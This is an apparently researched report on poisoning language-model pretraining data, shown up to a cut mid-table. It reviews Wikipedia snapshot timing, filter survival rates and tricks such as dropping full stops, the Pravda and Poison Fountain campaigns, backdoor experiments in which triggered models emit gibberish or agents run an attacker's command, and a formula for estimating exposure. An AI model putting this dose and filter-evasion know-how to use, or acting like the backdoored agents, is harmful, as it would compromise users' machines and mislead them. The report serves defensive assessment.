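A well-timed edit to Wikipedia can put false text in training data. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, called snapshots. If a false sentence is online when the copying program reaches its article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor deletes it from the site ten minutes later.

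The program that takes snapshots of Wikipedia followed a published schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. About 32% of reversed edits had stayed up for more than an hour. The team estimated from these figures that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single snapshot. The estimate assumes nobody blocks the attacker's accounts, and the researchers expect bans and editing limits to prevent poisoning on this scale. They made no edits themselves and based the estimate entirely on past editing records.

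Smaller Wikipedias tended to be more vulnerable. Of the 35 other languages the team studied, 22 were easier to poison than English, mostly because a shorter copying run is easier to predict. The median estimate was 8.2% of articles and the highest was 25.3%. Graf and colleagues also worry about models in less common languages because the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of a smaller body of text.

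Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots, so this route may still be open.

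### How much medical text comes from open sources

An attacker who cares about one subject needs to reach only the part of the corpus that deals with it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the medical material in The Pile, an open corpus, came from sources that accept unvetted text. The Pile combines web pages with more selective collections, and they counted how often chosen medical terms appeared in each collection.

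Most of the matches came from two collections of biomedical research, PubMed Central and PubMed's abstracts, where outsiders can't simply post text. According to a summary of the study by the market-intelligence company AMPLYFI, 27.4% of the matches came from vulnerable collections, such as Common Crawl.

This is the share of medical mentions that sat in places open to an attacker, and it doesn't mean that anyone had tampered with them. The figure would probably be higher for a corpus made mostly of web pages, such as Olmo 3's. The average also hides large differences between topics. Alber and colleagues found that terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent and that names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A few hundred planted pages would be a tiny fraction of everything written about blood pressure, but they could be a large part of the training text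 about an obscure drug.

### What filters and duplicate removal stop

Filters and duplicate removal like Olmo 3's can stop gibberish and mass copies of one text, but neither can directly stop a well-written falsehood. If someone published 300 differently worded fake reviews of the Halden pump, most filters would treat them the same as 300 honest reviews.

Two measurements from 2026 support this. Zhang and colleagues ran copies of public filtering pipelines on the output of three tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Poison Fountain supplies readable text and code with deliberate mistakes. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless generated pages. FineWeb, C4 and DCLM are public datasets that research teams made from Common Crawl, each with its own filters. The table gives the share of documents that survived filtering.

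| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes (imitating web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The low numbers are less reassuring when compared with the row for ordinary pages, because filters discard most of the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) puts the share left after one standard set of filters, modelled on the RefinedWeb dataset, at 13%. Poison Fountain's text passed more often than ordinary pages under two of the three pipelines, largely because it is in English and most of the raw crawl isn't. When it failed, it was usually because of a rule that removes pages where too many "words" contain no letters, as happens in technical writing. The same rule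 removed genuine documentation even more often.

None of the removals were due to errors in the text. Three members of the team checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of them. The DCLM pipeline's writing-quality classifier, used alone, would have kept 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of ordinary English pages.

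Code passed through filters at a much higher rate than text. The filters for StarCoder2, an open family of code models, let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Filtering lowered the share of defective files only from 66.5% to 65.2%. The 93.6% figure would apply if someone uploaded the code to public repositories. Poison Fountain instead delivers its code to web crawlers, and a developer's text filters might remove more of the code collected that way.

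Small changes in layout can matter more than content. Zhang and colleagues copied the layout of pages from a blogger's tarpit that had appeared in Common Crawl, and filled it with incoherent text. The FineWeb filters let through 91.9% of these pages. Removing the full stops from the ends of paragraphs cut that to 16.4%. The DCLM filters removed every page in both versions, which shows that a strict pipeline can stop nonsense, though it also discards almost everything else.

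The team also tested poisoned data from three earlier studies in which the poison had been shown to change a model. The poisoned data survived filtering at nearly the same rate as clean versions, with a difference of at most 6.4 percentage points. In one case, a filter that removes unpredictable wording caught some of the triggers, which were rare words, but the published pipelines don't include that filter. A phrase like "seven copper herons" would therefore probably pass if the text around it was normal.

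Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in archived pages with planted ones and measured how many survived. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters then removed most of the pages they were on, leaving 5.5%, slightly below the 7.2% of real comments that survived filtering. Removing duplicates made no difference. Counting the many pages that have no comments, 0.13% of the crawled pages would have carried the planted text into the corpus.

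For an attacker who posts only on pages with comment sections, multiplying the two survival rates gives a higher figure of about 4%, or one page in 25. This is still optimistic for the attacker, because the simulation skipped moderation and spam blocking. The researchers also tested the kind of rewriting that developers use to make synthetic data. This rewriting removed nonsense and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted factual claims survived in new words.

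All of these pipelines are public. OpenAI or Anthropic might strip out comments before filtering, or run code to see whether it works, and either step would stop text that got through in these experiments. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds pretraining surprisingly resilient to low-quality text, and a company that filtered less for this reason would let in more planted pages.

### The Pravda network

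The best-known claim of real poisoning comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. NewsGuard tested the chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

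In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). The researchers attribute these references to gaps in the available information. If reliable outlets haven't covered a rumour, a chatbot that searches for it may find little except the sites that spread it.

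The two results can be reconciled. NewsGuard chose stories that the network had promoted, and some of them probably had little reliable coverage. If the gap explanation is correct, chatbots should fail often on such questions, as NewsGuard found. Thirteen prompts are also too few to establish how often chatbots fail in general.

But the gap explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propaganda network could fill the gaps on purpose. The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for attempts to influence models through mass publication, but its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent". One clue to intent is that hardly anyone seems to read the pages. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one Pravda site.

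The more important problem for pretraining poisoning is that live search could explain nearly all of these results. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data". When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has almost certainly found that page through search. NewsGuard published its results on 6 March 2025, too soon for stories from early that year to have been included in pretraining, so if the chatbots got them from the web at all, they must also have found them through search. Only the older stories could plausibly have come from the corpus, and even for these, a chatbot might have accepted a false assumption in the question.

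DFRLab came closer to testing a corpus. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had been pretrained but not post-trained, with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine.

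This is strong evidence that the article's text was in Meta's training data. DFRLab thinks the likely reason is that Common Crawl had archived the page at least 17 times. Duplicate removal like Olmo 3's would have cut those copies to one, so copies on other websites may be a better explanation. The same method recovered nothing from a site belonging to another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Those pages may still have been in the corpus, because a model can't reproduce most of what it was trained on. The researchers couldn't meaningfully test the Pravda network, since most of its articles are newer than the model's data.

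DFRLab's experiment supports a narrower claim than its conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data. A model that completes an RT article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when a user asks about laboratories in Ukraine, and DFRLab doesn't report testing whether it would. RT wrote the article for human readers, and nothing indicates that anyone put it on the web to influence a model.

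### Poison Fountain and the crawler traps

The people behind Poison Fountain, by contrast, say openly that they want to damage AI models. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reported the launch on 12 January and described the organisers as people directly involved in developing AI. They ask website owners to place links that lead crawlers to flawed material. According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes an earlier report in The Register, an Anthropic paper from October 2025 inspired the project. In that paper, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents.

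That experiment is a poor guide to what Poison Fountain can do. The 250 documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain produces a different document for every request, with unrelated mistakes and no common trigger, so there is little reason to expect 250 of its documents to have a comparable effect.

Very little of Poison Fountain's output has turned up in public data. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 for pages from eight web addresses that Reddit users had named as serving such material. They found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, 495 from Nepenthes and 55 from the blogger's tarpit, all from addresses that the tools' developers run. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list didn't appear in the archive. The project's Reddit forum also suggests a small operation, since the developer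 wrote more than half of the posts with a known author.

The companies' own crawlers could have collected much more. A website owner can choose which crawlers receive Poison Fountain's text, and the campaign targets AI companies, which don't publish what they fetch. Even with access to the corpus, searching for a known passage wouldn't help much, because the service can send different text each time. Zhang and colleagues had to identify the documents from crawl records instead.

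The only case the researchers found of such material reaching a released pretraining dataset came from Nepenthes. Common Crawl captured 53 Nepenthes pages in 2025, early enough for FineWeb to include them. The researchers searched FineWeb's data from two crawls that had captured 36 of those pages. Among more than 443 million documents, they found one of the 36. It contains remarks such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% that the team's copy of the FineWeb filters had let through. This suggests that survival rates from reproduced pipelines are roughly right, although one page is too little evidence to confirm them.

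The page followed the whole path a poisoner would need, from a stranger's website through Common Crawl and a standard set of filters into text that developers can download for training. Its effect on any model would be negligible, and Nepenthes is designed to waste crawlers' time.

### No confirmed case in a frontier model

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly known case of deliberate pretraining poisoning changing a frontier model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the material they traced. DFRLab showed that an older model had memorised propaganda, and the chatbot audits can't separate the effects of the training corpus from those of live search.

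How reassuring this is depends on the kind of attack. A campaign that made a popular chatbot noticeably worse at programming, as Poison Fountain's organisers hope to do, would have a fair chance of being noticed, but a backdoor with an obscure trigger would not. A developer that found planted text during its own checks might also never announce it.

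## How much planted text is enough to change a model

Experiments on small models suggest that a few hundred planted documents can create a simple backdoor. In the largest of these experiments, 250 documents were enough to make a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. More dangerous behaviour took far more text. Researchers planted roughly 500,000 short documents to make an agent run an attacker's command about half the time.

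### Why the size of the corpus matters

Frontier models train on far more text than any model in these experiments. To apply the results to frontier models, an assessor has to know whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

The smallest amount of planted text that still affected the largest model trained by Hu and colleagues was 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus. If the effect depends on the planted text's share of the corpus, an attacker would need 50 million tokens to have the same effect on a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The planted documents in the experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so that would mean about 250,000 documents, and getting them into a corpus would take a campaign larger than the Pravda network's presence in Common Crawl. If the effect depends on the number of planted tokens instead,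 500,000 would still be enough, although they would make up only 0.000005% of the larger corpus. That is about 2,500 short documents, which one person with a language model could write and post.

If an attack's success depends on the share of training text that is planted, an assessor can't work out how much text an attacker needs without knowing the size of the corpus. OpenAI's figure of more than 10 trillion tokens for GPT-6 Astra would give only a minimum. However, adding clean training text would make the attack harder. If success depends instead on the number of planted documents, the undisclosed size hardly matters. Growth then helps the attacker because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a larger corpus offers more places to plant text while the amount needed stays about the same.

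### Early experiments at fixed rates

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison a model's pretraining data and then check whether the effect survived post-training. (A different Zhang led the Poison Fountain study.) They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an open corpus. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens (100 million) and was made to look like dialogues between a user and an assistant. The team then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, and trained them to prefer the better of two answers.

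The researchers tested four planted behaviours, each in separate models. Three needed a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the private instructions in the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another, or favour a false claim, such as California being larger than Texas.

The attack that made models produce gibberish worked best. After post-training, some poisoned models responded with gibberish to every prompt that contained the trigger and behaved like clean models when it was absent. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters also leaked more of their instructions than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The planted preferences also survived, but the team measured them by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to two prepared answers. This comparison shows that the model's leanings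 shifted, but not how often a user would see the shift.

The backdoor for harmful requests failed. Poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the team's measure, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to give coherent harmful replies.

The team also tried lower rates, but only for gibberish. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the lowest rate at which the backdoor clearly survived post-training was 0.001%, or a million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so a given rate always meant the same number of planted tokens, and the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

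*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports a similarly low figure for a more realistic harm. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. These models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. The attack needed no trigger, so any patient or doctor asking about the subject could have received a wrong answer.

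The team proposed a safeguard that doesn't require access to the corpus. A program compares the model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The 0.001% figure is again a share, so an assessor can't tell from it whether the same number of false articles would have any effect in a corpus a hundred times larger.

### The 250-document result

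Souly and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The standard corpus therefore ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount. The team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and ran every combination three times with different random starting conditions, which produced 72 models.

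The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. The attack didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model's corpus had one planted document for every billion tokens, compared with one for every 48 million in the smallest model's standard corpus. Despite this difference, the backdoor appeared after the models had seen similar numbers of planted documents. The runs with half and double the usual text isolated the effect of clean data by keeping the model the same, and that fourfold difference also had little effect.

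The results also fit those from 2024 fairly well when converted to tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 170,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000. Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw no clear effect at 100,000 tokens and a clear one at a million. The agreement is only rough, because one team tested its models after post-training and the other before.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on mixtures with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even when their poison rates differed fiftyfold.

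The researchers also tried starting the poisoning about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end. In each case the model learned the backdoor after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned text. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment, and here it held 1,024. The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no visible difference. An outsider couldn't arrange for whole batches of poison, so the test gives little indication of how many documents a real attack would need.

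The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, which is more relevant to a dataset supplier than to an outsider. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% in all three cases. The formula that best fitted these results was

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

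where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β rises, 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%, almost regardless of n. For the Pythia experiment, the best formula had no term for the amount of clean data at all.

These formulas describe the team's measurements but can't safely be extended to 10 trillion tokens. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit nearly as well, and that adding or removing a few results could change which fits best.

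### Clean text between the planted documents

The German backdoor in Pythia slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues stopped the poisoning and continued pretraining on clean text. In one run it faded quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so the trigger still worked some of the time when pretraining ended. How quickly it faded depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to show a pattern.

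Clean training also made the backdoor harder to discover by accident, which helps an attacker. Just after the poisoning, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set it off too, but further clean training largely stopped this.

If the count rule breaks down at frontier scale, the most plausible cause is forgetting. If 250 documents were scattered at random through 10 trillion tokens, the model would train on about 40 billion tokens between one and the next. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, the gap was about 1 billion. The clean training in most of the Pythia tests lasted 1,700 batches or somewhat more, only about 4 billion tokens. Nobody has shown whether a model retains enough of each planted document over gaps of 40 billion tokens for the effects to add up. A larger model might retain more, since larger models generally learn more from each example.

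*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found such a limit in fine-tuning. The researchers taught chat models to reply in German to someone called Michael, then varied the amount of clean data. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the peak rate of this behaviour was between 42% and 62% in every run, even after they added 400,000 clean examples. With 500, extra clean data weakened the behaviour once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400.

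So the clean data made much difference only when there was barely enough poison. The exact limit won't carry over to pretraining. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models learned their backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, even though nearly all of their training batches must have contained no poison. But 100 documents failed, so 250 may also have been close to the minimum, and an attack that barely works in a corpus of 260 billion tokens could fail in one of 10 trillion.

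### Agents that run an attacker's command

Gibberish and unexpected German are easy to measure but do limited harm. Hu and colleagues tested whether pretraining poisoning could make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with planted text at a rate of 0.1%. They then trained the models to work as agents through a computer's command line. This post-training used only clean data and had three stages: fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

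The team compared two triggers: a file path containing a company's name, and a rare string of characters that the attacker has to put where the agent will read it. They sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any answer contained the malicious command. The table gives the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded, alongside the success rate for a single try. All the numbers are for planted statements in ordinary prose, measured after the last stage of post-training and averaged over three training runs.

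| Model | File path, any of 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works is reasonable when the attacker can reach many users, since one compromised machine may be enough. The single-try rate is a better measure of the risk to one user on one occasion. With the rare string, that rate was below 2% even in the largest model.

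Some prompts were also much more vulnerable than others. In one of the 4-billion-parameter models, the rare string worked on about 4% of single tries. With 32 tries per prompt, it worked at least once on 20% of prompts, whereas it would have worked on 73% if all prompts had been equally vulnerable.

Results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file path, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so a single run is weak evidence about a given setting.

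The form of the planted text mattered even more. Imitated dialogues, which had worked for Zhang, Rando and colleagues, mostly failed here. In the largest model, they produced a 32-try rate of 3.2% with the file path and almost zero with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a supposed fact from prose and can use it in new situations, whereas from dialogues it learns a pattern of reply that later training easily overwrites. A poison count therefore applies only to the kind of text tested.

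The team also tried lower doses on the largest model with the weaker trigger, the rare string, using the same 100-billion-token corpus and one training run per dose. The 32-try rate fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, and the single-try rate was 0.07%, about one in 1,400. The slight rise at the lowest dose is probably noise. The backdoor was very weak but still real, because the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

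### Does the count or the rate decide?

In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, attack success rose with model size across three models, all trained on 100 billion tokens. Frontier developers normally train larger models on more text, which dilutes the planted text. Because the experiment did not increase the amount of text with model size, its trend does not establish that frontier models are even more vulnerable.

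Hu and colleagues also ran a few smaller tests with corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens for the three models. With 250 planted documents, the attack success rate was zero in all five combinations of model and trigger that they tried. The tests were very different from those behind the 250-document result, so they don't necessarily contradict it. These documents were short, with about 50,000 tokens in total, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues had planted. The behaviour was also harder to learn and had to survive post-training.

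With 50,000 planted documents and the rare string, the 32-try rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. This pattern doesn't match the similar rates expected if only the number of planted documents mattered, or the steady fall expected as the corpus grew if only their share of it mattered. With one run per setting, chance could account for much of the difference.

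Souly and colleagues' main experiment is still the best evidence, and it favours a fixed number of planted documents over a fixed share of the training data. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a larger experiment of this kind or a close replication of theirs, successful or not. The next table applies both rules to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens to show how much their results differ.

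| Experiment | Planted tokens | Original corpus | Needed if the count decides | Needed if the rate decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues, gibberish at 0.001% | 1 million | 100 billion | 1 million | 100 million |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish from 250 documents | 420,000 | 260 billion | 420,000 | 16 million |
| Hu and colleagues, agent command at 0.0005% | 500,000 | 100 billion | 500,000 | 50 million |

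The amount of planted text needed may depend on the behaviour being planted. Clean text almost never contains a phrase like "seven copper herons", so training on more of it should not weaken the phrase's link to pancakes. A planted preference for the Halden pump has to compete with other pages about bicycle pumps, which recommend other brands. A larger corpus contains more of those pages, so the planted ones make up a smaller share of the text about pumps. It is therefore plausible that backdoors depend on the number of planted documents, while preferences depend on the planted share of text about their subject, but none of these experiments tested the two side by side.

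General damage to a model does appear to follow the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora containing corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality roughly followed the formula

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a were 2, cutting the rate to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. If a were 1, it would cut the damage to a tenth.

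Standard theory predicts that a is 2. Halder and colleagues found values that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and length of training. They also built a mathematical model in which a can fall below 2. In that case, dilution protects a model less than standard theory implies, but it still gives some protection. A campaign like Poison Fountain, which is meant to make models worse in general, therefore has to keep pace with the corpus as it grows.

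Until someone tests a much larger corpus, an assessor should use both columns of the table. For a simple backdoor with an unusual trigger, it is sensible to plan for the lower figure. Half a million tokens would then be a warning level, although that might turn out to be too little. For a planted opinion on a popular subject, the higher figure is probably more accurate.

### What post-training removes

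Users only interact with a model after post-training, so a backdoor that post-training removes does them no harm. The 250-document experiment didn't include post-training, but Souly and colleagues tried a simplified version of it on the poisoned Pythia model. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the German backdoor's attack success rate fell to nearly zero, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%.

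Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived much more training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file path had a 32-try rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the average was 30.2%. According to the researchers, the pretrained model didn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, and clean fine-tuning made the backdoor usable by teaching the model that format.

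The outcomes may differ because post-training removes behaviour that it directly trains against. Souly and colleagues used training examples that countered the exact behaviour they had planted. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained their models to refuse harmful requests, and of their four backdoors, only the one for harmful requests did not survive. Hu and colleagues' clean data contained nothing that dealt with the planted command. If this explanation is right, ordinary safety training gives some protection against backdoors that unlock forbidden answers, but much less against unusual behaviour that nobody thought to train against.

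Two other findings fit this pattern less well. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, especially from larger models. But they had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which gave them far more control than an outsider has. Graf and colleagues saw planted brand preferences fade in their larger models, while those that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted survived. The two teams planted different amounts of text and measured preferences differently, so the disagreement may have nothing to do with post-training.

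### From test models to frontier models

Some of the evidence points to more danger at frontier scale. Larger models were easier to backdoor in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, and no harder in Souly and colleagues', where the corpus grew with the model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning that made them leak instructions, but found no clear trend for the other behaviours. In these experiments and in Alber and colleagues', the poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary checks, so a developer would see no drop in quality that might reveal the poisoning.

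The high success rates are less alarming at the scale of a frontier corpus. Hu and colleagues' 92.7% success rate required a poison rate of 0.1%, which would be 10 billion tokens out of 10 trillion. Zhang, Rando and colleagues argued in 2024 that an outsider could reach 0.1%, but their calculation doesn't carry over to a frontier model. They combined Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an open corpus to get about 0.27%. English Wikipedia contained about 3 billion tokens when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Even if it has doubled in size, the whole encyclopedia, used once, would make up only 0.06% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

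If the count determines whether the attack works, the same attack would need 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. An outsider is more likely to manage the smaller doses. The evidence for those consists of gibberish before post-training and an agent command that appeared once in about 1,400 tries. The dose for the stronger trigger, the file path, is less clear. The smaller models showed no lasting effect with 2,500 documents, and Hu and colleagues don't report results at that dose for the 4-billion-parameter model.

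The planted behaviours were also narrow. A model only has to break down to produce gibberish, and the agents only had to reproduce one fixed command. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that poisoning can teach a model to adapt a command to the machine it runs on, or to write subtle security flaws into a customer's code. Such behaviour would be more useful to an attacker and harder to notice. Planting it might also take many more documents, because the model would have to learn a general skill instead of a string of characters.

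The training also differed from a frontier laboratory's. None of these teams included a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's. Long, clean midtraining might weaken a backdoor, but if the developer's quality filter favoured the planted pages, midtraining could repeat them just before post-training. Frontier agents probably also go through far more reinforcement learning than 200 short tasks, which would give the developer more chances to train the behaviour away if the trigger appears during training.

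The researchers put the planted text straight into the corpus, so their counts leave out pages that a crawler would have missed or a filter removed. An attacker who needs 2,500 documents in the corpus would have to publish more than that, how many more depending on the developer's pipeline. Repeating pages during training could reduce the number needed. Hu and colleagues trained their models on a single pass through the corpus, whereas Olmo 3's developers repeated the highest-rated pages up to seven times. These experiments don't show whether a model learns as much from seven copies of one planted page as from seven different pages.

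## Estimating exposure without the corpus

To apply the poisoning experiments to a commercial model, an assessor needs to know how many of an attacker's pages would end up in the model's training corpus. Nobody outside the company can count them, but an assessor can estimate the number by measuring what share of pages end up in an open corpus and allowing for ways the hidden corpus might differ. For current frontier models, the resulting range of estimates is usually too wide to determine whether a small attack would work.

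### The steps of an estimate

The procedure has six steps:

1. List the sources that the developer admits to using.
2. Choose an open corpus as a stand-in for the hidden one.
3. Divide the sources into classes according to who can write to them.
4. For each class, estimate the chance that a crawler fetches a planted page, the chance that the page survives filtering, and the number of times the model trains on it.
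5. Multiply these by the number of pages the attacker plants in that class, and add up the classes.
6. Repeat the calculation with low and high values, and report the range.

As a formula, this is

E = Σ (N × c × k × r)

where N is the number of pages planted in a class, c is the chance that a crawler fetches one, k is the chance that the planted text then gets through extraction, filtering and duplicate removal, and r is the average number of times the model trains on a page that got through. The sign Σ means adding up all the classes. E is then the expected number of times the model trains on a planted page. Leaving out r gives the expected number of different planted pages, which is the better figure to compare with the experiments, since nobody has shown that repeated copies work as well as new pages.

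For GPT-6 Astra, the first step yields four sources: Common Crawl, the pages GPTBot collected, users' conversations, and private datasets that OpenAI doesn't name. Outsiders can inspect only Common Crawl. An assessor has to assume that GPTBot's pages are roughly as exposed to poisoning as Common Crawl's. The private datasets can't be measured, so it is more honest to leave them out of the calculation and list them as unknown.

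The third step matters because an outsider's chances depend on the kind of site. Separate classes would cover new websites; open but moderated sites, such as forums and wikis; and newspapers and journals that choose what they print. Some pages, such as newspaper articles with open comments, belong to two classes.

Graf and colleagues carried out the calculation for comment sections and got 0.13% of crawled pages, but the result depends heavily on small choices. It includes a 5.5% chance of getting through the filters, which is the product of three pass rates: simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained. An attacker who commented only on English pages would avoid most of the loss at the language filter, which would raise the rate to about 0.3%.

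The share of pages with comments is less certain. The 3.4% that Graf and colleagues used includes every page with a comment system, whether or not a stranger could post there. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. Applying that share lowers the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. For an attacker who visits only pages with comments, the rate is about 4% because the 3.4% no longer applies.

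An estimate therefore has to state what its rate is a percentage of. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random from the crawl to get 250 comments into the corpus. The same attack would take only about 6,300 pages at a rate of 4%, if the attacker tried only pages with comment sections and every site accepted the comment.

Better writing doesn't seem to improve the attacker's odds much. Graf and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using earlier results as feedback, but the comments' survival didn't rise significantly. This is probably because the filters score a whole page, and one comment hardly changes the score. So for this class, an assessor can base k on how ordinary pages survive, without guessing how skilled the attacker is.

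Multiplying the estimates in the last step also multiplies their uncertainties. If c, k and r could each be three times too high or too low, the result could be 27 times too high or too low. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and a factor of about seven in each direction would be more reasonable. But the errors may well be related, because a developer that cares a lot about quality might crawl fewer obscure sites and also filter more strictly.

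### Open corpora as stand-ins

Four public collections are useful as stand-ins, each for a different part of the calculation.

| Stand-in | Size | Date | Filtering | How to search it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
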